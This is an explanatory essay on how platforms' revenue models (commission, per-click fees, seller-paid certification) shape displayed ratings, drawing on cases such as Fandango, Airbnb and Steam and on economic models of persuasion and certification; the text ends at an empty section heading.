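# How a platform's revenue model shapes the metrics it displays

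## What a displayed metric is and how its host earns money

Many websites publish scores, counts and rankings of the things they list, and most of those sites earn money from what readers do next. Fandango, for example, is an American site that sells cinema tickets, and it sells more of them when a film looks good. BGR's *Why You Should Be Wary Of Online Movie Ratings, Especially On Fandango* reports an analysis by the news site FiveThirtyEight, which found that almost no film on Fandango has fewer than three stars out of five.

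The host is the organisation that collects and displays ratings, rankings, counts or contest results. The rated party is whoever or whatever they describe, such as a film, a seller, a bond issuer or an AI developer. A displayed metric is the number, badge or rank order that the public sees, as opposed to the data behind it. A revenue model is who pays the host, and for what. How far the revenue model shapes the metric is harder to establish than the Fandango case suggests, because scores run high for many reasons unrelated to money.

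### The parts of a displayed metric

A host makes at least six decisions in turning customers' opinions into the stars on a page: whose data to count, how to average them, what scale to use, how to round, what order to list things in, and what to leave out.

Hosts rarely count everyone's ratings. Yelp (2026), the US site for reviews of local businesses, calculates a business's average only from the reviews that its software "recommends". By Yelp's count, these were about 78% of the roughly 21 million reviews that people contributed in 2024. According to SEAmod, a moderator on Amazon's seller forum who quoted the company's help page, Amazon ignores a star rating from someone without a verified purchase until that person adds text, a picture or a video. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared two travel sites and found that Expedia accepted a hotel review only from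 someone who had booked a night at that hotel through the site in the previous six months, while TripAdvisor accepted one from anybody.

A host also decides which users to ask for reviews. On 30 October 2019 Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, began to prompt players to review games they had recently played. Steam had been receiving about 17,000 reviews a day, and afterwards it received about 70,000. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, inferred that the prompt appears after about three hours of play. Using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games, they compared players of the same games just above and just below that point, before and after the launch. After the launch, players just above it left 4.25 times as many reviews as players just below it, and the jump in the share of positive reviews at that point grew by 6.6 percentage points.

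Until January 2025, Booking.com showed the plain average of a hotel's guest reviews from the past three years. It then moved to a weighted formula, which Mellinas, Di Nolfo-Aiassa and Martin-Fuentes (2025), in *The weight of a review*, worked out from 100 Spanish hotels and 74,882 reviews. Reviews from the last twelve months count for 85% of the score, those from the year before for 10%, and those from the year before that for 5%. If a hotel had equally many reviews each year, and guests gave it 9 in both older years and 8 in the latest, its plain average would be 8.67 and its weighted average 8.15. Real hotels' ratings seldom change that much between years, and most scores in the sample moved by less than 0.1 of a point under the new formula. However, a short burst of fake reviews now does more damage.

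The scale can mislead readers even if no one alters the average. Mellinas, Martínez María-Dolores and Bernal García (2015), in *Booking.com*, found that the site's scores then ran from 2.5 to 10, not from 0 or 1 as researchers had assumed. The midpoint of that scale is 6.25, which looks better than middling to a reader who assumes the scale starts at 0.

Some platforms also round the ratings they display. Airbnb, the marketplace for short-term rentals, and TripAdvisor both rounded averages to the nearest half-star, so a 4.3 and a 4.7 both appeared as 4.5. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers collected these ratings between 2015 and 2020 for *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*. Rounding is a form of pooling, which means showing the same score for different levels of quality so that readers cannot tell them apart. Over 71% of US listings on Airbnb displayed five stars in 2019, and Decker (2022),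 in *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?*, estimates that pooling all adequate listings at the top rating raises the company's market share and profit.

The default order is the order in which a host lists items when the user has not chosen one. Scores often affect it. Valve, for example, tells developers that it is less likely to feature a game whose score falls below 40%. The order may also change how people shop. *Price Competition Under Platform-Mediated Search* (2024) simulates how a platform's revenue changes, assuming that sorting sellers by rating leads a further 5 to 15% of customers to look at ratings first.

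Omissions are the hardest part of a metric to see. eBay's percentage of positive feedback ignores buyers who leave no feedback. In an example from the business school Chicago Booth, two sellers each have 99 positive comments and one negative, so both score 99%, although one made 120 sales and the other 150. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis instead divide positive comments by all transactions, which gives 82.5% and 66%. Hosts also often hold better evidence than they display. *Quality Externalities* (2026) describes a measure of Airbnb listings based on guests' later bookings. Steering customers to listings one standard deviation higher on this measure causes them to take 29% more trips afterwards. Guests choosing a room see star ratings but not these booking histories. Some omissions could directly earn the host money. In *Safety Reviews on Airbnb*, Culotta, Jin and colleagues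 (2023) point out that a critical review may put a buyer off the platform altogether, which gives the host a reason to make such reviews less visible.

### Informative, flattering and engagement metrics

Suppose a shop sells two kettles, each with ten reviews. One leaks, and seven buyers gave it five stars while three gave it one. The other works, and six buyers gave it five stars while four gave it four.

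An informative metric helps its reader predict quality and choose better. The average rating does that here, since it is 3.8 for the leaky kettle and 4.6 for the sound one. A flattering metric makes the rated parties, or the host, look better than the underlying data warrant. The share of five-star scores flatters the leaky kettle, which leads on that measure by 70% to 60%. Amazon has tried something similar, replacing the row of stars and the review count with a single star and the percentage of reviewers who gave five, as ZDNET's *Amazon changed how product ratings look, and it's just not helpful* reported. An engagement metric, such as views, likes or votes, counts or encourages use. The number of reviews is also an engagement metric, and because it is ten for both kettles, it doesn't help a shopper tell which one leaks.

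These labels depend on the setting. Where nearly everyone gives four or five stars, the share of fives may separate items better than an average rounded to the nearest half-star, and a count helps a reader judge how far to trust an average. A metric can also serve one purpose and fail another. Steam's prompt barely changed how well scores agreed with critics in the period near its launch, so buyers could still use them to choose between games, but it became harder to notice when a game had got worse. Chen and colleagues tested a label with fixed percentage boundaries, like the store's own, against downturns in reviews from the first two hours of play. Among reviews just above the three-hour line, the label responded to 42% of those downturns before the prompt's launch and 12% afterwards.

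### Who pays the host

Seven revenue models cover most hosts. For each one, the table lists the people the host cannot risk annoying and the distortion to expect if the host chose what to display based only on money.

| Revenue model | Whom the host must please | Distortion one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Commission: a share of each sale | Buyers about to pay, and the sellers they pay | High scores, pooled near the top |
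| Pay per click: a fee for each visitor sent on to a seller | Sellers who buy the clicks | A default order that favours the highest payers |
| Fees from the rated party, or issuer-pays when the fee is for the rating itself | The rated party | Lenient grades; selective disclosure, meaning several measurements and publication of the good ones |
| Advertising | Advertisers, and the users whose attention they want | Engagement metrics in place of informative ones |
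| Contest or trading fees | Entrants and traders | Counts and rankings that encourage another entry or trade |
| User subscription | Readers | Little flattery; useful detail only for those who pay |
| Grants | Funders | Metrics that match the funder's priorities, or that exaggerate reach |

The last column holds predictions, and other incentives may work against some of them. A host that talks a buyer into a bad purchase may lose the buyer. Zervas and colleagues cite research on eBay and Airbnb in which people who had a poor experience with one seller were less likely to return to the site. In the model in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025), a platform that can set its own commission comes under pressure to make ratings more accurate.

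Hosts also mix their sources of income. In the second quarter of 2026, Yelp had a monthly average of 510,000 paying advertising locations and net revenue of $376 million. This is advertising money, but it comes from the kind of local business that Yelp rates, so the row on fees from the rated party also applies.

### Other reasons for high scores

Rating inflation means displayed scores that are higher than quality warrants, or that rise while quality does not. It is common. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) cites a study in which more than 90% of eBay sellers had at least 98% positive feedback, and gives similar figures for Uber, Airbnb and Amazon. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) reports that average public ratings on the freelancing site oDesk rose from below 4 stars to about 4.8 over nine years. None of these figures alone shows that a revenue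 model caused the inflation, because customers and sellers can produce the same pattern on their own.

Airbnb guests and hosts review each other, and a guest who has met the host may hold back criticism to spare the host's feelings or avoid a bad review in return. *Review Text as a Leading Indicator of Displayed Reputation* (2025) recounts an experiment on Airbnb that hid each side's review until both had written one. Retaliation and ratings both fell, though Zervas and colleagues describe the bias from such reviews as rather small.

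Unhappy customers often leave without rating. Garg and Johari note that more eBay transactions end in a dispute than in negative feedback, and that when researchers induced more Airbnb guests to write reviews, more of the reviews were negative. On Steam, however, the players who reviewed because of a prompt were more positive than the rest. A host's missing reviews could therefore raise or lower the score, and nobody can assume in advance which.

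Fake reviews are the third rival explanation. Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner has seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner, where the average hotel has 120 reviews. They also estimated that a hotel next door to such an independent hotel has six more fake negative reviews than an isolated one. Fake reviews matter most among low-quality businesses and products. In *Do Bad Businesses Get Good Reviews?* (2020), which compared several review sites, Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, attributed about half of Google's higher average rating for low-quality businesses to fake reviews. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) cites evidence that the Amazon products with purchased reviews are mostly poor ones.

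The host chooses whether to look for fakes, prompt silent customers or hide reviews until both sides have written. A host that profits from high scores has less reason to do these things quickly, so even when fake or polite reviews are behind a high score, the host may have been content to leave them up. Some hosts do act, and Yelp says its systems filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025.

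### Four tests of the host's influence

The most direct test is to compare two displays of the same data. BGR reported that Fandango's data gave the comedy *Ted 2* an average of 4.1, but the site showed 4.5 stars. Polite raters, customers who leave no rating, and fake reviews had already affected the 4.1, so they cannot explain the extra 0.4. An accident could explain it, and Fandango blamed a software bug. Errors are harder to attribute to chance when nearly all of them favour the host, but outsiders can look for that pattern only where they can access the underlying numbers.

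Another test is to compare scores before and after a change in who pays. If a host that earned its money from subscriptions starts charging the businesses it rates, and scores climb while the businesses and reviewers stay the same, the fee is the likely reason. The case is stronger when only some businesses pay, because the others show what would have happened without the fee. But payers differ from non-payers (a café that starts spending on promotion may also have hired a better cook), and hosts change several things at once. Anyone looking for the effect of a new fee at Steam in late 2019 would have found more positive reviews even without a fee, because of the prompt.

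Researchers can also compare the same items on hosts that earn money in different ways. Airbnb properties averaged 4.7 stars and TripAdvisor hotels 3.8. When Zervas and colleagues compared a couple of thousand properties listed on both sites, the gap in averages shrank to 0.1 stars, so most of the original difference came from the kind of place on each site. Still, 14% more of the matched properties had 4.5 stars or above on Airbnb than on TripAdvisor. One would expect this from a host that earns commission, but Airbnb also differs from TripAdvisor in having guests and owners review each other and in requiring a completed stay before a review. Zervas and colleagues say they cannot determine the cause.

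An outside measure of quality improves this kind of comparison. *Do Gatekeepers Develop Worse Products?* (Raval, 2023) sorted local businesses into quality tiers, using signals from consumer protection authorities as well as the ratings, then compared each site's ratings with the tiers. Google and Facebook gave higher ratings than Yelp and the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about companies. But Google, Facebook and Yelp all earn most of their money from advertising, so the revenue model can hardly explain why their ratings differ.

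A controlled experiment removes most of these doubts by assigning people to different designs at random. Garg and Johari analysed one on a large online labour market, which added a question to the form that clients fill in after a job. Some clients saw an ordinary numeric scale, while others chose from phrases that leaned towards praise, such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired". On the numeric scale, 80.6% of freelancers got the top mark, but fewer than 35.8% got the top phrase on the verbal scales. The verbal answers were also more informative, since clients were up to 30.8% more likely to rehire someone after giving the top verbal rating than after giving the top number. The freelancers and the work were alike across the groups, so much of the inflation came from a shared habit of giving five stars to anything acceptable, and changing the wording weakened that habit.

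An experiment like this isolates the effect of a design but doesn't reveal the host's motives. To study those, researchers also have to record revenue and check whether a host uses the other version after finding that the informative one reduces its sales.

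## Why a host may profit from showing less information

Suppose a site lists items whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, all at the same fixed price. Buyers cannot see an item's quality, and they buy only if they expect it to be at least 6, the lowest quality worth the price. The average quality is 5, so a site that shows no metric sells nothing.

### Exact scores or a single badge

If the host shows exact scores, buyers buy every item that scores 6 or more, which is 40% of the listings. Those items average 8, so buyers gain 2 points per purchase on average compared with not buying. Across all listings, including unsold ones, the average gain is 0.8 points.

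Now suppose the host drops the scores and puts one badge on every item above 2. The badged items average 6, which is just good enough, so buyers take all of them and the host sells 80% of its listings. Buyers gain an average of 2 points on the half of these items above 6 and lose an average of 2 points on the half between 2 and 6. As a group, they do no better than if the site did not exist.

| What the host shows | Average quality of the items it recommends | Listings sold | Buyers' average gain per listing |
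|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% | 0 |
| Exact scores | 8 (items scoring 6 or more) | 40% | 0.8 |
| Badge above 6 | 8 | 40% | 0.8 |
| Badge above 4 | 7 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Badge above 2 | 6 | 80% | 0 |
| Badge above 1 | 5.5 | 0% | 0 |

A host that earns a dollar of commission on each sale makes $40 per hundred listings if it shows exact scores and $80 if it shows only a badge for scores above 2. A host that charges buyers for information prefers exact scores, because they are worth up to 0.8 points per listing to buyers, and nobody would pay for the badge.

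The badge for items scoring above 6 works as well as exact scores for everyone, because these buyers make a yes-or-no decision and only need to know which side of 6 an item falls on. Pooling scores is therefore harmless here unless the host sets the cutoff in the wrong place. Exact scores would be more useful if buyers had different standards, since someone who insists on an 8 learns too little from a badge that starts at 6.

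### Persuading buyers who know the rule

The buyers in this example know that the badge starts at 2 and buy anyway, so they are not deceived. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate the same effect with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence she acquits everybody, and with a perfect investigation she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent, so an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60.

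If the audience is rational, the only restriction on this kind of design is that the audience's beliefs must average out to what it believed at the start. In the badge example, 80% of listings have an expected quality of 6 and 20% have an expected quality of 1, which averages to 5, the quality of the site as a whole. The host cannot raise that average, but it can give as many listings as possible an expected quality that is just sufficient and leave the few that remain with a low one.

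Kamenica and Gentzkow also give conditions under which a sender gains from doing this: the audience does not already do what the sender wants, and a small change in its beliefs would not change its mind. Both hold for buyers who need a 6 and expect a 5. If the same buyers would settle for a 4, they would buy every listing without seeing a score, and exact scores could only reduce the host's sales. A host paid by commission therefore has most reason to publish something when buyers are wary, and then only enough to get them to buy. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) lists research in which similar cutoffs are optimal for telling customers about queues and for telling buyers of sales leads about the size of a market.

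The argument assumes that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. A host meets this condition if it sets a rule that buyers know and sticks to it. If the host in the example secretly gave the badge to every item while buyers still thought it started at 2, it would sell all its listings, and buyers would lose 1 point per purchase on average. A known rule can take away everything buyers might have gained from the site, but it can't make them worse off than they would be without it. Buyers had no such protection from Fandango's inflated score for *Ted 2*, whether or not anyone intended the inflation. Openness need not reduce the host's profit, either. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026), a platform that wants to sell whichever product pays the higher commission never earns less with a transparent algorithm than with an opaque one.

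The result also depends on fixed prices. When sellers compete on price, buyers who cannot tell products apart take the cheapest, and in the limit the sellers' profits fall to zero, as *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) points out. A host that takes a percentage of those sales earns less too. *Price Competition Under Platform-Mediated Search* finds that, with two sellers, displaying their average ratings weakens price competition and raises the revenue of both sellers and the platform. Finer-grained ratings also raised revenue in its simulations. So a host on commission may want to show more information if its sellers are undercutting each other, and less if prices hardly move.

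### When sellers respond to the metric

In the badge example, the listings stay the same whatever the host displays, but real sellers may stop taking care if careless rivals get the same badge. Hiroaki Chiba-Okabe and Joshua Plotkin, of the University of Pennsylvania, model this response in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*.

In the model, good sellers deliver what they sold, and bad sellers keep the money and deliver nothing. An honest sale gives the buyer and the seller a gain of r each. In a fraudulent sale, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. Because r is below 1, sellers gain more per sale by cheating. The host takes a commission c on every sale, honest or fraudulent, and labels each seller good or bad. The true-positive rate, α, is the share of good sellers labeled good, and the false-positive rate, β, is the share of bad sellers labeled good. Buyers know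 both rates and buy when they expect to gain. Sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more.

Take r = 0.85, c = 0.72 and α = 0.9. After commission, a good seller keeps 0.13 per sale and a bad seller 0.28. If nearly all sellers were good, buyers would ignore the labels, bad sellers would earn more than twice as much as good ones, and cheating would spread. Once there is enough cheating, buyers refuse anyone with a bad label. Good sellers then earn α(r − c) per visit from a buyer, which is 0.117, and bad sellers earn β(1 − c), which is 0.028 if β is 0.1. Good sellers are now ahead, so their share recovers. The market settles where buyers are exactly indifferent about buying from a seller with a bad label. At that point, the share of good sellers is

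(1 − β) / (r(1 − α) + 1 − β).

This comes to about 91% when β is 0.1 and about 88% when β is 0.4. The host loses some commission when good sellers leave, but it gains more because the bad sellers who replace them now sell more often. The share of visits that end in a sale rises from 91.5% to 91.9%, and the host's revenue rises by about 0.4%.

The host can raise β only so far. At β = 0.4, bad sellers earn 0.112 per visit from wary buyers, slightly less than good sellers do. The market survives only while α(r − c) > β(1 − c), which with these numbers fails once β passes about 0.42. Beyond that point, bad sellers earn more than good ones even when buyers trust only the good label, so good sellers dwindle until buyers trust no label and the host's revenue falls to zero.

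As β goes from 0.1 to 0.4, fraudulent sales rise from 4.7% to 8.7% of visits, buyers' average payoff drops by 10%, and buyers lose nearly 28 times what the host gains. With these values, the host has only a weak incentive to show less information, and a modest cost that the model leaves out, such as refunds or customers who never come back, would remove it.

The host's incentive to distort its labels also depends on what accuracy costs. If accuracy is free, the host does best by recognising every good seller (α = 1). Its revenue is then the same for any β below the cap, so it loses nothing by labelling bad sellers accurately. To study the costly case, Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin start from a natural accuracy that a simple system achieves without effort, such as α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and charge the host for improving on it. Over a wide range of values, the host maximises its profit by paying to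 raise α while letting β rise above its natural level, so bad sellers get the good label more often than if the host had spent nothing.

This changes when the host can set its own commission. The cap on β is α(r − c)/(1 − c), which shrinks as c grows, because a commission takes a larger share of an honest seller's thin margin than of a cheat's wider one. With r and α as above, the cap is 0.65 at a commission of 0.45, 0.42 at 0.72 and 0.23 at 0.80. A host that wants the highest commission must therefore give honest sellers a clearer advantage in the labels, or it will lose them. In the simulations, the most profitable commission was typically above 80% of r, and the best β often fell below its natural level. Buyers gain from the extra accuracy and sellers pay for it. Only a host whose sellers have few alternatives can charge such a high commission.

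The model is simple in other ways. A label takes one of two values and does not depend on earlier labels, and sellers cannot buy fake reviews. No buyer deals with the same seller twice, so the model is a poor fit for shops that depend on regular customers.

### How good an item must be to earn a like

A host can also loosen a metric without changing any individual rating, by telling raters what the top mark means. Uber, for example, tells riders that five stars means the ride went without issues. In *A Theory of Likes*, Benkert and Schmutzler (2026) examine which standard a host would choose to sell as much as possible. Raters in their model are always truthful and give a like to anything that was worth at least some minimum to them, and the host sets that minimum.

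A buyer chooses between a product that one earlier customer has rated and an unrated alternative. Suppose 40% of products are good (worth 1 to everyone), 10% are bad (worth 0 to everyone), and 50% are divisive (worth 0.5 on average, but more to some people than to others), with tastes evenly balanced. If the host sets the lowest useful standard for a like, customers like everything that is not bad, so 90% of rated products get a like. If it sets the highest, customers like only the good products, so 40% do. Buyers follow the ratings under both standards, so a host that earns money on the rated product prefers the low one. But compared with having no ratings, buyers gain 0.14 per choice from the high standard and only 0.065 from the low one.

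If instead 40% of products are bad and 10% are good, these two gains are reversed. Buyers now mainly need to avoid bad products, and the low standard, which helps them do that best, also sells the most. Benkert and Schmutzler prove more generally that, for balanced tastes, the interests of host and buyers conflict when good products outnumber bad ones and coincide when bad ones outnumber good ones. A lenient rating scale is therefore weak evidence of distortion in a market full of scams, and better evidence in one where most products are sound.

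When tastes are lopsided, buyers may do best with a middling standard for a like, because they can then also learn from it what most people prefer. The host still sells the most with the lowest standard, at least if good products are as common as bad ones.

This conflict depends on where the alternative is sold. Buyers in the model always buy one of the two products, so if the host earned the same commission on both, its income would not depend on the standard and it would have no reason to loosen it. The result applies to a host whose buyers might otherwise shop elsewhere, as in Decker's estimates for Airbnb.

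### When the rated party pays

Many certifiers earn their money from sellers rather than buyers. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that, in a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

A variation on the badge example shows how a certifier can earn a lot while revealing little. Quality again runs evenly from 0 to 10, but now buyers pay whatever they expect an item to be worth, and sellers can buy a certificate for a flat fee. Suppose anyone who pays the fee gets a certificate. If buyers assume an uncertified item is worthless, they pay 0 for it and 5 for a certified one, so every seller is willing to pay a fee of up to 5. If the certificate instead states the exact quality, sellers of low-quality items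 have no reason to buy it. The best flat fee is then 2.5, only the better half of sellers pay it, and the certifier makes 1.25 per listing instead of 5. Sellers pay the uninformative certifier to avoid the suspicion that falls on anyone without a certificate.

The profit from showing less depends largely on the flat fee. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, prove that a certifier whose fee depends on the grade can earn the same profit while disclosing everything. In the example, it would charge 7 for certifying a 7 and 3 for certifying a 3, which also averages 5. With a flat fee, it has to pool weak sellers with strong ones, or the weak ones will not pay. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators favoured flat fees for credit-rating agencies because a fee that rises with the grade rewards generous grading. Pollrich and Strausz assume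 that certifiers grade honestly, so their result does not address that concern, but it suggests that a rule against grade-based fees may lead to coarser grades.

*Seller-paid Ratings* (Kovbasyuk, 2022) drops the assumption that the rater is honest and lets it report whatever suits it, given what the seller pays and how many buyers will rely on it in future. Precise ratings are possible if the payments are public. If they are secret, the seller can offer more for the top grade. Buyers expect this and stop trusting fine distinctions, so only broad rating bands remain credible. A wide top band is harder to corrupt because the seller would have to pay the higher fee for every product in the band, while buyers value each one only at the band's average. This looks like rating inflation, although buyers interpret the ratings correctly. Kovbasyuk concludes that the law should require raters to publish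 their fees.

Other models of seller-paid certification put the cutoff in different places. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests tend to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard and tests fewer sellers. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that a certifier charging fees prefers noisier certificates, but these still separate sellers above and below a point near average quality. It also finds that the certifier cannot take all the gains.

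Charging buyers instead of sellers does not always lead a host to show more. In the badge example, a host paid by buyers preferred exact scores, but *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) concludes that sellers should pay when a certifier sells its checks one at a time. Buyers pay for a check when they are unsure, so a certifier paid by buyers sets its price to keep them as unsure as possible. When sellers pay, a missing certificate is a warning, so buyers learn something even about products that nobody has checked. The model assumes that the seller knows the quality and that the certifier never lies. A host that sells subscriptions to all its scores has less reason to keep its readers in doubt.

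Pooling does the most damage when sellers choose their own quality. Saeedi and Shourideh (2020), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, model two equally common kinds of seller, one of which can exert effort at lower cost. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and a seller's average quality equals its effort. A rater that reveals everything can charge each seller 0.25, and the sellers choose efforts of 0.5 and 0.8. If the rater pools all results above 0.353, it can charge 0.259, but efforts fall to 0.458 and 0.59. The rater earns 4% more, while average quality drops by about a fifth. Albano and Lizzeri (1997), in *A monopolistic market for certification*, had earlier found that a monopoly certifier gives noisy signals when sellers choose their quality. Sellers then produce less quality than they would if buyers knew everything, though the market still works better than it would without a certifier.

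In *The Dual Role of Ratings* (Vong, 2019), the rating scheme that earns the rater the most is opaque, and it also produces the largest total gain for the market. In the model, a firm sells to a long line of customers, each of whom sees only the firm's current rating. If ratings reveal everything, a competent firm can build a reputation and then reduce its effort. A scheme that keeps customers slightly unsure makes the firm keep proving itself. The result requires that the rater commit to its scheme permanently and that effort not cost the firm too much.

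### Lost trust, returning users and rival hosts

In most of these models, the host is limited because buyers work out what its metric is worth. When the badge cutoff moves from 2 to 1, the average quality of badged items falls to 5.5 and sales fall from 80% to zero. Real buyers learn the cutoff slowly, if at all, so this limit is weaker in practice. They may also become suspicious of the wrong things. *Suspicious Perfection* examines markets where a reward for high scores attracts manipulation, and where a better score can be less convincing than a worse one. It assumes that good and bad sellers with the same honest score face the same costs and gains from manipulation.

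Returning users can give a host a reason to keep its badge strict even if they never work out its rule, because they notice what they bought. Suppose each buyer who gets an item worse than a 6 regrets it, and the host loses k later sales as a result. Per hundred listings, a badge for items above 2 brings 80 sales and 40 regrets, and a badge for items above 6 brings 40 sales and no regrets. Lowering the cutoff from 6 toward 2 adds one regret for every extra sale, so in this example the host's best cutoff is 2 if k is below 1 and 6 if k is above 1. On eBay and Airbnb k is above zero, but whether it exceeds 1 on a given site probably depends on how often people use the site. A food-delivery app has more to lose from a disappointed customer than a site for booking wedding venues.

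Buyers benefit most from competition between hosts when the hosts compete for them. A site with exact scores offers buyers 0.8 per listing, while a site with the loose badge offers them nothing, so buyers who can compare the two will leave the second. *How to Mismatch Consumers* (2026) notes that competition can give platforms a reason to increase what consumers gain, and that a platform charging consumers for access can have the same reason even without a rival, since it collects part of that gain through the fee.

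When the rated party chooses the host, the effect of competition is less certain. Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In the model in *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019), the leading certifier sets a high standard and the follower sets a minimal one, so a seller who would fail with the first can go to the second. Sellers may also look for whichever certifier will give them a higher grade, and *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* cites evidence that bond ratings became less accurate when competition between rating agencies increased.

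## Hosts paid by commission or by the click

Fandango, Airbnb and eBay all earn money when someone buys through their sites, so each has a reason to display scores that, like the loose badge, are just good enough to get people to buy. Outsiders have compared all three sites' scores with better evidence, and two economists tested a more demanding measure on eBay. Trivago compares hotel prices and earns a fee per click. When Australia's consumer regulator sued it, two expert witnesses examined the algorithm that chose which price to highlight, and the court published much of what they found.

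### Fandango's stars and the rounding bug

FiveThirtyEight's 2015 analysis covered 437 films on Fandango. Each film's page displayed its rating in half-star steps, but the page's publicly viewable source code contained the average to one decimal place. FiveThirtyEight found *Ted 2*'s average of 4.1 there.

The software bug that Fandango blamed could have produced the gap between displayed stars and stored averages if it always rounded up to the next half star. A 4.1 would gain 0.4 stars and a 4.5 would gain nothing. If films' averages fell evenly across the decimals, the typical gain would be 0.2 stars, far too little to explain why almost no film on the site had fewer than three. The high ratings came mostly from the stored averages, which fixing the bug would not have changed.

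IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes gave low scores more readily than Fandango, according to HuffPost's *Fandango's Movie Ratings Are Full Of Crap, Says FiveThirtyEight*. FiveThirtyEight compared the sites using 146 films, which R Documentation's *Be Suspicious Of Online Movie Ratings, Especially Fandango's* describes. Each had critics' and users' scores on both Rotten Tomatoes and Metacritic, a score on IMDb, and at least 30 fan reviews on Fandango. Comparing the same films rules out the possibility that Fandango simply listed better ones, but its reviewers may still have been kinder. The data scientist Alex Olteanu argues on freeCodeCamp that ratings for a large sample of films should cluster around the average and thin out on both sides. That seems reasonable for critics, who often watch what an editor assigns, but people who buy tickets choose films they expect to like, so their honest ratings should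 lean high.

Fandango has since gained control of one of those harsher sites, Rotten Tomatoes, and owned most of it by the time FlowingData published *Flawed Rotten Tomatoes ratings* (2023). Rotten Tomatoes' critics' score is the percentage of reviews that are positive. A film that every critic mildly likes therefore scores 100%, while a mixed review that finds a film's failures fascinating counts as negative. A ticket seller might welcome the high scores for mildly liked films, but Rotten Tomatoes adopted the formula long before Fandango bought the site, so Fandango's revenue cannot be the reason for it. Comparing scores for similar films before and after the purchase would be a better test of Fandango's influence.

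### What Airbnb's five stars cost its guests

In December 2019, Airbnb displayed five stars for a listing if its average rating was at least 4.75. Most US listings met that threshold. Decker models what Airbnb, its guests and property owners would have gained or lost if ratings had revealed quality exactly.

The logic resembles the badge example, except that travellers differ in how good a place must be before they choose it over a hotel or staying at home. Suppose that three flats have qualities of 5, 7 and 9, and that 10% of travellers book a flat they expect to be a 5, 70% book one they expect to be a 7, and 90% book one they expect to be a 9. If the platform shows exact scores, the flats get 10, 70 and 90 bookings from every 100 travellers who look at each, or 170 in total. If it shows five stars for all three, travellers expect the average, 7, from each, and the total rises to 210. The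 worst flat gains 60 bookings and the best loses 20.

Pooling raises the total because most travellers have middling standards. It would stop doing so if Airbnb included very bad flats. Adding one of quality 1 would lower the expected quality to 5.5. If only 20% of travellers book at that level, the four flats would get 80 bookings in total. A host in this position does best by revealing quality below some cutoff and pooling everything above it. Decker interprets Airbnb's ratings this way, with informative steps from 1 to 4.5 stars and one broad category at the top.

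Decker estimated the effect in dollars using 2018 and 2019 data from 56 US destinations, which had about 56% of the country's Airbnb listings. The data include prices, estimated occupancy and the share of listings with five stars, but not listings' true quality, which nobody can observe. Decker therefore searched for the spread of quality, and the other unknowns, that would make the most profitable design in the model reproduce what happened in each market. Differences between cities help to estimate these unknowns. Where hotels are poor or expensive, Airbnb needs to do less persuading, so the model predicts a lower threshold for five stars and more listings above it.

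Decker estimates that pooling cost guests $288.2 million over the two years, or 3.5% of the value they got from each night. About 11% of that loss came from owners making less effort, and the rest from guests sometimes choosing badly because they couldn't tell average places from outstanding ones. By the same estimates, Airbnb's profit rose by $17.9 million, or about $1 for every $16 that guests lost. Owners' combined profit rose by $103 million, but pooling moved $747 million from the best owners to owners of medium quality.

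These estimates depend on the assumption that Airbnb chose the most profitable design in every market. If guests had given all those five-star ratings out of politeness, without encouragement, the method would still treat the result as Airbnb's choice and infer a spread of quality consistent with that choice. The $288 million is therefore an estimate of what the ratings cost guests if Airbnb designed them for profit, and it can't be used as evidence that Airbnb did so.

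Decker does offer separate evidence that Airbnb could influence what guests' ratings meant. Airbnb threatened to remove listings whose average fell below an unpublished threshold. Owners on internet forums put it at around 4.6 and thought it varied by city. Some left notes asking guests to give five stars for anything acceptable. A four-star rating therefore penalizes the owner, whether Airbnb meant to make its listings look better or only to remove bad ones.

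Airbnb's later behaviour counts somewhat against the profit explanation. In late 2019 it began testing averages with two decimal places, and it eventually adopted them everywhere. Travellers could then distinguish a 4.76 from a 4.98, which had both appeared as five stars. If Airbnb had profited from hiding that difference, it would have had a reason to keep hiding it. But the profit Decker estimates is small, about $9 million a year, compared with Airbnb's worldwide revenue of $6 billion in 2021. Even a slight increase in returning guests could have been worth more.

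Booking.com also earns its revenue largely from commission, yet its scores for 35,344 US hotels in January 2022 were much more spread out than Airbnb's. This suggests that commission does not always lead to pooling. Decker argues that Booking.com has less power to shape what travellers believe because they can read about the same hotel on Expedia, TripAdvisor and Google. A spare room on Airbnb often has no reviews anywhere else. The comparison is inconclusive because the two sites list different kinds of property, and matching similar properties might shrink the gap, as it did between Airbnb and TripAdvisor.

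### Changing the words on a rating form

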